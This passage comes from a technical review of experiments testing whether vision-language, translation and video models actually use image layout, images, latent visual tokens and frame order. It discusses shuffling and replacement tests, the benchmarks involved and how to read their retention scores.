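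In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues averaged the image tokens in groups, reducing them from 576 to 256, 64, 16 and 1, and retrained the model each time. Even with a single token, accuracy on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5%. They suggest that the model relies mostly on what is in the picture, or that the benchmarks hardly test detailed spatial reasoning. Because they retrained the models, the experiment is better evidence about the benchmarks than about how the original LLaVA works.

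An average can also preserve some of the image's layout. Like the sum in Deep Sets, it discards the order of the tokens but not information inside them. If one vector encodes "cup, on the left" and another encodes "plate, on the right", their average can still contain both facts. A detailed map of the image is unlikely to survive averaging over 576 tokens, but a rough layout might.

Qi and colleagues attribute the tolerance for shuffling to the size of the image vectors. The lengths (norms) of these vectors ranged from about 10 to 1,000, while those of text tokens were between about 0.3 and 1. With rotary embeddings, the attention score of two tokens is

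$$\frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert \cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens, $d$ is the number of entries in each, and the angle $\phi$ depends partly on the distance between their positions. Very long image vectors would produce enormous scores and drown out the text. In their account, the model learns to compensate by giving image tokens little attention, which also weakens the effect of their positions.

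The measured lengths alone do not establish this hypothesis about training. A longer vector scales up the whole score, including the part that depends on position, so the argument rests on the compensation. LLaVA's language model also rescales every token's vector before it computes attention scores, which should cancel much of the difference in length. Retraining LLaVA with shorter image vectors improved its score on CV-Bench 2D by 3.3 points, which fits the hypothesis but does not show that long vectors explain the result of the shuffle.

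### Position inside the image tokens

The shuffle has a simpler possible explanation. LLaVA's image encoder adds its own position embeddings to the patches, so the vectors that leave it may already encode where each patch was. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, describe the vector of the patch at position $p$ approximately as

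$$x_p = s_p + u_p + \varepsilon_p ,$$

where $s_p$ represents its content, $u_p$ depends only on its position, and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small remainder. Shuffling moves $x_p$ to another place in the sequence, but $u_p$ moves with it. The language model receives two signals about position, one from the token's place in the sequence and one from inside the vector, and the shuffle falsifies only the first.

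Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, made the two signals conflict. In one of their tasks, a picture shows three coloured squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour to the left or right of the middle one. Suppose red is on the left and blue is on the right. They computed the image tokens for a second picture with these two colours exchanged. Then they took the tokens for the second picture's right-hand strip, which contains the red square, and put them into the left-hand places of the first picture. They did the reverse for blue. The tokens for red were still in the left-hand places in the sequence, but their vectors had been computed for a square on the right.

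Qwen2-VL-7B's answer for the colour on the left changed from red to blue, so it used the position encoded in the vectors rather than the order of the tokens. The change was reliable only when Cui and colleagues also moved the background above and below the squares. Simple classifiers trained to read an object's position from its own tokens also worked on the background tokens around it, so the encoder spreads layout information across much of the image.

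They also tried to remove this information by replacing each object's vectors with those of the same object alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. The table gives accuracy before and after the replacement. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Squares | Coloured shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
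| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

On the squares, Qwen2-VL-7B kept 40% of its above-chance accuracy. The drops may overstate its reliance on the encoder, because the replacement vectors falsely indicate that each of the three objects is in the middle. The score of 19%, well below chance, suggests that the intervention did more than remove a clue.

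The remaining accuracy came at least partly from the order of the tokens. After the removal, Cui and colleagues swapped only the squares' vectors inside the language model. In the middle layers, this reversed the answers, so the language model had worked out the arrangement there by itself. Token order therefore gives the language model a second source of layout information, which matters less when the encoder also supplies the layout.

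Pixtral, by far the least accurate of the models, is an exception. Swapping its vectors before they entered the language model had no effect, and swapping them inside it had an effect only from the eighth layer on. Pixtral apparently builds the layout mainly from the order of the tokens. Shuffling the tokens should therefore harm its spatial answers more than Qwen's, which would be easy to test.

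Natural photographs gave similar results. Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal in the image tokens and asked how two objects were placed relative to each other. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when they strengthened random directions instead. These figures are upper bounds because Cui and colleagues used the best strength for each picture. They also tested a single strength chosen on separate examples, using small samples of 31 left–right errors and 21 above–below errors. Strengthening the position signal corrected 32% of the left–right errors and 38% of the above–below errors, compared with 16% and 19% for random directions.

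### Does this apply to LLaVA?

LLaVA 1.5 was not among the five models in these experiments, so the evidence about it is less direct. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, found that the encoder's position embeddings in LLaVA form clear rows and columns. They also trained classifiers to recover each image token's row and column from its vector inside the language model. The classifiers' accuracy rose until about the 14th layer and then slowly declined. But the images were not shuffled, so each token's place in the sequence also revealed its position in the image, and the language model may have added some of this information itself.

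Kang and colleagues studied 11 models, including the one that Qi and colleagues had shuffled. In one experiment, they gave a model a photograph and its mirror image, then replaced the photograph's image tokens with those of the mirror image at different layers. In early layers, this largely reversed the model's judgement of left and right. In later layers, replacing the image tokens had no effect, but replacing the text tokens did. In the layers between, replacing only the tokens for the objects' names was enough to change the judgement. The models had evidently transferred each object's location from the image tokens to its name.

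This experiment shows that the models used the layout, but not which signal they used, because a mirror image changes both the order of the contents and the positions inside the vectors. Next, Kang and colleagues isolated the part of an object word's vector that changes with the object's location, and altered it to indicate the opposite side. This reversed a median of about 64% of the judgements across the 11 models. Noise of the same size reversed 29.5%, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the vector.

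When LLaVA answered a spatial question wrongly, the locations encoded in its object words tended to be wrong too. Kang and colleagues conclude that the language model was using the locations it received, and that the image encoder had probably failed to identify the objects properly. The vector-length explanation, in which the language model underuses position, could also be true, since a model could both receive poor information and use it poorly.

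Tests of this kind are of little use when a model already scores at chance, because its score has little room to fall. Liu and colleagues gave models photographs of two objects, each with four possible descriptions of their arrangement. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 24.8%, which is chance, and its score hardly changed when they replaced the tokens of one object with an average image vector.

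In the same test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the tokens of one object lowered the model's success at drawing a box around that object from 84.5% to 19.6%, but lowered its accuracy on spatial relations only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered that accuracy to 95.4%. When Liu and colleagues replaced both the object's tokens and those bordering it, accuracy fell to 89.7%. They conclude that judging a relation requires only an object's rough location, not its exact outline. This agrees with the finding that the surrounding background also encodes where an object is, and it means that replacing only the object's own tokens is a poor way to remove its position.

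The original shuffle is still good evidence that LLaVA's accuracy on the four benchmarks hardly depends on the order in which the language model receives the image tokens, but it doesn't show that LLaVA ignores where things are. Qi and colleagues made simple drawings with objects placed at random, so the colours alone could not answer questions such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?". The unshuffled model answered 79.6% of these questions correctly.

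Shuffling the tokens of those drawings would help show where that ability comes from. If accuracy held, the language model would have to be getting position information from the vectors themselves. If accuracy fell to chance, the model would probably be relying on token order, and the benchmark scores would have stayed steady mainly because few of the questions require that order.

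## Do multimodal models use the image at all?

Shuffling image tokens tests whether a model uses the layout of an image. A more basic test for multimodal models, which combine text and images, removes the image or substitutes an unrelated one to find out whether the model uses it at all. These tests treat the text as the content and the image as the structure, so the distinctions between capacity, learned use, usefulness and need still apply.

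### Unrelated pictures in machine translation

Researchers ran into this problem early in systems that translate a photograph's caption using both the text and the photograph. The photograph can resolve ambiguities in the text, such as whether the English word "player" refers to a man or a woman, which German usually has to specify. The standard dataset, Multi30K, contains about 30,000 English captions with their photographs and translations.

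*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, 2018) tested three systems that translate these captions into German. Each system received the correct sentence with either the matching photograph or one from another example. Elliott shuffled the photographs among 1,014 examples five times and scored the translations with METEOR, which measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

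| System | How the image enters | Own photograph | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| trgmul | Multiplies the vectors of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| decinit | Sets the starting state of the network that writes the translation | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| hierattn | The network attends to regions of the image as it writes | 55.0 | 53.3 |

The small drop for decinit and the larger one for hierattn were statistically significant. Elliott also measured the probability that each system gave to the reference translation. The right photograph raised this probability for trgmul and hierattn but not for decinit. The image therefore affected trgmul's probabilities but not its METEOR score, much as the second input of the toy classifier with weights (0.6, 0.4) was used but didn't affect accuracy. Only hierattn was sensitive on both measures, which may be why Elliott reports one sensitive system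 in the abstract and two in the body of the paper.

The system that depended most on the image was also the least accurate. Unrelated photographs made its translations worse partly by introducing false information. With one such photograph, it translated a caption about a man with Mardi Gras beads as one about a man with a Hawaiian shirt. Elliott suspected that the dataset gave systems little reason to use the images. The German translators had worked without seeing the photographs, and an earlier study had found that only 13% of the German test translations needed editing to match the images.

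### Translating incomplete captions

In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) tested this suspicion by training new models on captions with words removed, mostly for translation into French. With complete captions, the best models with images scored 70.9 on METEOR and the text-only model scored 70.6, which was not a significant difference.

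The advantage from images became significant when only the colour words, about 3% of the text, were masked. On the affected sentences, models that attend to the image got 44.5% of the colours right, compared with 32.5% for the text-only model. When the main nouns, about 26% of the words, were masked, the best model with images beat the text-only model by 4.2 points. Giving that model unrelated photographs lowered its score by 9.7 points, which put it 5.5 points below the text-only model.

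In a third experiment, they kept only the first few words of each caption. They also trained "blinded" models, which received unrelated images in both training and testing. This is a retrained shuffle, while the unrelated images in the third column below are a test-time shuffle.

| Words kept | Right image | Unrelated image at test time | Unrelated images throughout | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
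| First 4 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| First 6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| First 12 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

With four words, the right image raises the score 3.7 points above text alone, but replacing it with an unrelated image lowers the score by 6.4 points. This leaves the model 2.7 points below text alone because the unrelated image gives it false information. The blinded models avoid this loss because the image is useless during training and they learn to ignore it, so they score about the same as the text-only model.

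The same thing happens when text is missing for a practical reason, as in simultaneous translation, where systems start translating before they have the whole sentence. In *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020), unrelated images harmed translation much more when the system had received only a few words than when it had the full sentence.

Models of this kind therefore learn to use images when the text is incomplete. Because Caglayan and colleagues also changed the training data, these results don't show that models trained on complete captions use images.

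### How an ignored image can raise the score

Systems with images nevertheless often scored slightly higher than text-only systems on complete captions. To find out why, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built a model in which one can read off how much of the image gets through. It computes

$$H = H_{\text{text}} + \Lambda \odot v ,$$

where $H_{\text{text}}$ represents the sentence, $v$ represents the image, and $\Lambda$ is a set of learned "gates" between 0 and 1 that multiply the entries of $v$. At 0, a gate blocks the image completely.

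The average gate value started above 0.5 and shrank during training to less than $10^{-14}$ on every test set. At that value, an image vector of ordinary size has no effect on the translation. This is more direct evidence that the model ignores the image than an unchanged score after shuffling, since a model could make some use of the image without its score changing. Yet on one English–German test, the model scored 42.0 on BLEU, another measure of similarity to a reference translation, compared with 41.0 for text alone.

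Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to regularisation, which means any change to training that discourages a model from fitting accidents of its examples. A common method, weight decay, penalises large weights. Random noise can do the same. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$, and training adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the input, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. The average squared error is then

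$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalizes large weights. The noise contains no information about $y$, but it can make the model more accurate on new examples by keeping the weights small. A translation network is not linear, so the equation does not apply exactly, but an uninformative image vector could have a similar effect early in training, while the gates are open.

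Multi30K is small, and its captions are short and repetitive, so overfitting is a problem. Shrinking the text-only model from 49.1 million to 2.6 million parameters raised its score on the same test from 38.3 to 41.0, a much larger gain than adding the image did.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues retrained three kinds of multimodal model with random vectors in place of the image vectors. In 18 comparisons across six test sets, the models with images did better than the text-only model 14 times, and the models with noise did better than it 13 times. The models with images did better than those with noise 10 times and worse 8 times. A text-only model with well-chosen weight decay also did about as well as the models with images. In the gated model, both images and noise led to slightly smaller weights than text alone, as the explanation predicts.

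These comparisons don't prove that regularisation explains the whole gain, and Wu and colleagues did not formally test for equivalence. But noise produced the same gain, so the content of the images can't have mattered much.

They also repeated the masking experiment, hiding about 45% of the words.

| Gated model | BLEU, complete captions | BLEU, masked captions | Average gate, masked captions |
|---|---|---|---|
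| No image (text-only model) | 41.0 | 11.4 | – |
| Real images | 42.0 | 14.8 | 0.047 |
| Random vectors | 41.5 | 11.4 | 0.032 |

With masked captions, real images helped and noise did not, so regularisation cannot explain that gain. But the gates opened almost as far for noise as for images, so an open gate is poor evidence that a model gets anything useful from the image, although a closed gate is good evidence that the model ignores it. Later work, such as *Beyond Triplet* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), used test sentences that are ambiguous without the picture.

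### Answering questions about missing images

Modern vision-language models often answer questions about pictures they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models 200 questions about images without including the images. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" when asked for the number on a licence plate. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked which tissue a slide showed. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage.

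They then ran four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations). The others were MMMU-Pro, with questions from many academic subjects, and two benchmarks of questions about videos, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For each pair of model and benchmark they computed

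$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} .$$

After the image was removed, the models' raw retention averaged 70–80%. Retention ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Like any raw retention, the mirage score is misleading when guessing often succeeds. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all had yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of $50/70 = 71\%$, even though all of its above-chance accuracy depended on the images.

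For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each model answered correctly without images. These counts can be corrected for chance accuracy, which is 25% on MMMU-Pro (four options) and 20% on the other two (five options).

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
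| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

With the text alone, every model still does much better than guessing. But the correction makes a large difference, especially for Gemini-3-Pro, which is the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pair they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. That would require every mirage score to be above 50%, but by their own counts, two of Gemini-3-Pro's are not.

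Accuracy without images also depends on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories of question. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were there. The warning may instead have made the model more cautious. Either way, a baseline that comes from asking a model to guess may underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

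Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model as a structure-blind baseline, using 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options must therefore contain strong clues, but the result doesn't show whether the other models or the radiologists used them.

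A proposed filter called B-Clean deletes every question that any of the compared models gets right without its image. It deleted 74–77% of the questions on the three benchmarks in the table. Many of those may well have needed the image, because at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On the filtered MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the score expected from guessing.

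### Does the model ignore an image it is given?

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. If the text and the image both indicate the answer, a model can combine them, or use the image and fall back on the text when the image is missing. The toy classifier with weights (0.4, 0.6) depended more on $s$ than on $c$, yet it kept perfect accuracy when $s$ was set to 0. Asadi and colleagues accept this point and say they do not claim that models never use images. In the table, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA was 37 points higher with the images, which is evidence that models do use them.

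Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a definition that separates the two questions. For a question $Q$ with image $V$, let $V'$ be another image that could have come with the same question. They measure

$$G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ gives the model's probabilities for the possible answers and KL is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. A model ignores images if $G = 0$. Its behaviour when the image is missing doesn't enter into the definition. Ordinary training data contain no missing images either, so training does not penalise a model for answering without one, however well it uses the images it gets.

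Ahmed and colleagues also prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a training loss only $I(A; V \mid Q)$ higher than the best possible model that uses them, where $A$ is the answer. This difference is the task's need for structure, as defined earlier. If the question nearly determines the answer, using the image barely lowers the training loss. The need varies greatly between kinds of images. Across ten kinds, from X-rays to documents, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

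One study tested ten models on questions paired with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, or a wrong image of another kind. Before any special training, the models gave answers in 45% to 88% of cases that the image could not support. Using wrong images makes this test more relevant than one that leaves the image out. However, a model that fails to detect a mismatch can still use the image when it fits the question.

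Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, compared models' responses to questions with and without the image. They called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. Sometimes two paraphrases of a question about the same image received different labels. The researchers trained simple classifiers on such pairs to predict the label from the model's internal vectors in the run with the image.

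Over three benchmarks, the classifiers were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the responses scored 65% and 52%, respectively. Other classifiers reached up to 97% on one benchmark, but they also used the vectors from the run without the image, and the labels depend on that run.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models produce mirages in two ways, by answering from clues in the text or by forming a false internal picture and answering from that. Their main evidence comes from VQA-RAD, where mirage-like responses were very common even though the question's text did not raise the probability Ovis gave to the correct answer. However, many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model will often give the same answer twice by chance.

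The study adds evidence that something inside the model when it is given the image is related to how it would respond without the image. It doesn't show that the model ignored the image in the mirage-like cases, because a model that used the image would also give the same answer with and without it if the text and image agreed. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and the two sources as a hypothesis.

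### Testing "visual thoughts"

Some vision-language models produce extra tokens before they answer. Many of these tokens are continuous vectors that don't correspond to words. The models' designers intend them as visual thoughts, such as a rough map of how far away things are. Models often score higher with these tokens, but as with pictures in translation, the gain may have nothing to do with their content. Extra tokens give a model more computation, their fixed position may serve as a cue, and learning to produce them may regularise the model.

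Zhang and colleagues designed the Token Replacement Test to distinguish between these explanations. It changes the tokens just before the model uses them and keeps the question, the image and the number of tokens the same.

| Replacement | What the model receives | What the result can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own tokens, taken out and put back | If accuracy is unchanged: a fault in the replacement procedure |
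| Zero | Vectors of zeros | If accuracy holds: that the score depends on the values of the tokens |
| Random | Independent noise | If accuracy holds: that the score depends on the information in the tokens |
| Distribution-matched | Noise with the same average and spread as real tokens | If accuracy holds here but falls with plain noise: that the fall came from lost information and not from unfamiliar values |
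| First-repeat | Copies of the first token | If accuracy holds: that the score depends on differences between the tokens |
| Oracle | Correct tokens, for example from a true depth map | If accuracy does not rise: that the model makes good use of tokens and is held back only by their poor quality |

First-repeat is the weakest of these as a test of content because it preserves the first token's information. For models that produce a varying number of tokens, Zhang and colleagues also give each replacement the same number of tokens as the model had produced.

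They trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to produce depth tokens and asked them which of three, four or five marked points in a photograph was closest to the camera. One version of each model used continuous tokens, and another used discrete tokens, which are chosen from a fixed list as words are. They also tested three existing models: Mull-Tokens, CoVT and Mirage (unrelated to the paper by Asadi and colleagues). The table gives accuracy in percent.

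| Model and task | Identity | Zero | Random | Matched | First-repeat | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, continuous (depth) | 74.5 | – | 72.6 | – | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen, continuous (depth) | 68.5 | – | 67.2 | – | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA, discrete (depth) | 77.7 | 73.7 | 68.8 | – | – | 78.8 |
| Qwen, discrete (depth) | 71.2 | 58.9 | 51.3 | – | – | 80.6 |
| Mull-Tokens (visual perception) | 63.7 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 63.7 | – |
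| CoVT (CV-Bench 2D) | 76.3 | 59.0 | 21.4 | 74.7 | 76.3 | – |
| Mirage (spatial planning) | 76.3 | 51.5 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Mirage (depth) | 26.1 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 22.8 | 26.6 | 25.0 |

Qwen with continuous tokens is the clearest case of a model that improved without using the tokens' content. It scored almost 10 points higher than a version trained without depth tokens, which scored 58.9%, and most of that gain remained when noise replaced the tokens. LLaVA's continuous tokens brought no gain, since the version without them scored 76.7%. The appendix also lists the weight of the depth-prediction loss as zero for that LLaVA run. If this is right, nothing directly trained its tokens to represent depth.

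The depth test has 372 questions, less than half the number needed in the earlier example to establish equivalence within 2 points. LLaVA's drop of 1.9 points with noise amounts to seven questions. The results rule out a large effect of the content but not a small one.

The discrete tokens are the main exception. Random discrete tokens describe a false depth map, so false information could have caused part of Qwen's 20-point drop. But correct tokens raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.4 points, which is hard to explain unless the model uses their content. For LLaVA, the correct tokens added only 1.1 points, or four questions.

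CoVT is the model mentioned earlier whose accuracy collapsed with plain noise but hardly changed with matched noise. Zeros lowered its accuracy by 17 points, which is also consistent with the model needing values in a familiar range. Mirage's accuracy on spatial planning fell by 25 points with zeros but did not change with matched noise.

Mirage's 26.1% on depth is at chance, which is the average score from guessing among three, four or five points. Its drop to 8.1% probably occurred because the zeros stopped it from giving readable answers, and the test counts unreadable answers as wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that Mirage is much more sensitive on depth.

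Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found much the same in four other models. As replacements, they used zeros, noise, and tokens computed from part of an unrelated image, which look realistic but contain nothing relevant. On two benchmarks, every model stayed within 2 points of its original accuracy with at least one uninformative replacement. They point out that one such replacement is enough to show that a model can reach that accuracy without the information in its tokens, even if harsher replacements disrupt the model.

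They blame the training data. In most of that data, the extra tokens represent a cropped part of the picture, which the model can already see. As a positive control, they trained one of the models on puzzles about rotated shapes, with tokens that showed the rotation. Guessing would solve 25% of these puzzles. The model solved 86% when given correct tokens but only 33% with tokens it produced itself, so it had learned to use the tokens but not to produce good ones.

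*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that, during training, could see the image only through tokens it produced. When tested under the same restriction, this model scored 70.5%, while a model trained without the restriction scored 43.4%, no better than guessing. The tokens therefore contain visual information that the model can use, but this test can't measure how much the model relies on them when it also sees the image directly.

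## Do models of video and time series use the order of events?

Most video models take in a video as a few dozen still frames, sampled at regular intervals and supplied in order. Shuffling the frames keeps every picture intact but removes the order of events. On most benchmarks, shuffling hardly lowers accuracy. Song and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on up to 300 questions per benchmark, giving them 32 frames per video, both in order and shuffled. The median retention of 96% mentioned earlier comes from this audit.

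The 96% is the median for the 51 benchmarks that remained after Song and colleagues screened 115. They excluded those on which a model came within 5 points of its normal score when given much less information, such as the answer options alone, the question without the video, a single frame, or short written descriptions of the frames. The video therefore mattered on the remaining benchmarks, though some of their questions may still be answerable without it. The choice of footage mattered more than its order, since median retention on the same benchmarks was 78% when all 32 frames came from one tenth of the video.

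The papers introducing 15 of the benchmarks claim that they test temporal reasoning, but on six of these, models kept more than 90% of their accuracy after shuffling. Only seven of the 15 had passed the easier tests, and on six of those seven, models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy after shuffling. So at least five of the six benchmarks on which shuffling hardly lowered accuracy had already failed an easier test. Song and colleagues separately grouped benchmarks by the ability that most of their questions require. Of the 18 in the temporal group, six failed because the answer options revealed too much, and none failed because of shuffled frames or short excerpts.

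The figures for single benchmarks are less reliable than the median. Gemini kept 98% of its accuracy on TemporalBench and 48% on TVBench, both of which are meant to test the understanding of time. Song and colleagues also report a retention of 215% on v-HUB, where Gemini scored 64% with the frames in order. That would imply an impossible accuracy of 138% with the frames shuffled, so the retention must have been calculated from a smaller set of questions.

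### How many questions need the order?

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted the questions of seven popular benchmarks by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them. A question counted as needing no video if both models answered it correctly without the video. It counted as needing the frames but not their order if both models answered it correctly with the frames in order and after each of two shuffles. It counted as temporal if either model answered it correctly with ordered frames and wrongly with shuffled ones.

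| Benchmark | No video needed | Order not needed | Temporal | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 35% | 38% | 9% | 19% |
| EgoSchema | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| Video-MME | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 19% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| LongVideoBench | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| MLVU | 29% | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| LVBench | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

The temporal share could be too high, because a single change from right to wrong can make a question count as temporal, and Feng and colleagues don't compare these changes with those between two runs on ordered frames. It could also be too low, because the unclassified questions include many that neither model could answer even with the frames in order, and some of these may well depend on that order. The table still explains why total scores hardly move. If shuffling affects only 9% to 23% of questions, and some of the changes go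 from wrong to right, the net effect on a benchmark will be small. Gemini 1.5 Pro even did better on EgoSchema after shuffling, as did GPT-4o on NExT-QA.

### Videos that differ only in time

A film of a door opening, played backwards, shows a door closing. Both versions contain the same frames, so without their order you can't tell whether the door is opening or closing, just as you can't tell who bites whom from the words "dog", "bites" and "man" alone.

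*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from pairs of this kind. Each of its 600 items has two short videos and two questions. The videos show the same objects in the same setting but differ in one respect that involves time, such as whether a girl walking in a park speeds up or slows down. Volunteers acted out more than half of the videos, and the others came from the internet or from simulations. Each question has two possible answers, and the right one for the first video is wrong for the second. In the main score, a model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16.

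The table shows how GPT-5 did with one frame per second of video.

| Input | Single answers | Both questions about one video | One question about both videos | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 67.2% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| Frames shuffled | 49.6% | 23.2% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 32.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 26.6% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

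Shuffling removed GPT-5's advantage over guessing. Its scores of 10.7% and 3.0% are lower than guessing would give because the two shuffled videos in a pair look much alike, so a model often gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. Answering this way gets 50% of single answers right but never all four.

Raw retention hides this loss because GPT-5 kept $49.6/77.3 = 64\%$ of its accuracy on single answers. Song and colleagues report a similar raw retention of 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on TimeBlind.

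TimeBlind is a good positive control for the results on ordinary benchmarks, because it shows that shuffling can disrupt a leading model when the answer depends on time. But the size of the drop may exaggerate GPT-5's reliance on order. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Even after shuffling, the cup's position varies between frames only in the first video, so a model could in principle still answer correctly. If shuffling also made GPT-5 fail on such pairs, part of the drop came from its difficulty with scrambled videos, which is the extrapolation problem again.

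GPT-5 was also far from perfect with the frames in order. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48.2% of the items right, while people got 98.2%. Gemini's score rose to 56.2% with five frames per second but was only 49.7% with ten. Both models date from 2025, so models from late 2026 may do better.

### Which questions suffer

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about very brief events. Of a sample of events they timed, 88% lasted a second or less. They then shuffled the frames for three models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after shuffling, by type of question.

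| Type of question (number) | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something happened (135) | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17.8 → 18.5 | 32.6 → 34.1 |
| How many times it happened (472) | 21.4 → 11.0 | 14.2 → 10.8 | 17.2 → 8.1 |
| How it happened (308) | 34.7 → 26.3 | 23.7 → 22.1 | 31.2 → 28.6 |
| What resulted from it (85) | 30.6 → 24.7 | 16.5 → 11.8 | 27.1 → 23.5 |
| All (1,000) | 27.3 → 19.4 | 17.8 → 15.4 | 24.4 → 19.2 |

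Shuffling the frames lowered overall accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. It did not harm answers about whether something happened, since one frame that shows the event is enough. It roughly halved two models' accuracy on counting. To count a ball's bounces, a model has to know which frames belong to the same bounce, and shuffling mixes frames from different bounces. The differences in the last question type are less certain, because InternVL's drop of 4.7 points is only four questions.

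Guessing inflates these scores less than usual. Some of the questions have no answer options, and for the rest, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it under several different orders of the options. The three models kept 71%, 87% and 79% of their accuracy, well below the median of 96% on other benchmarks. These percentages depend on the mix of questions in Moment-Video, almost half of which are about counting. If every question had been about whether something happened, the same three models would have seemed not to use order at all.

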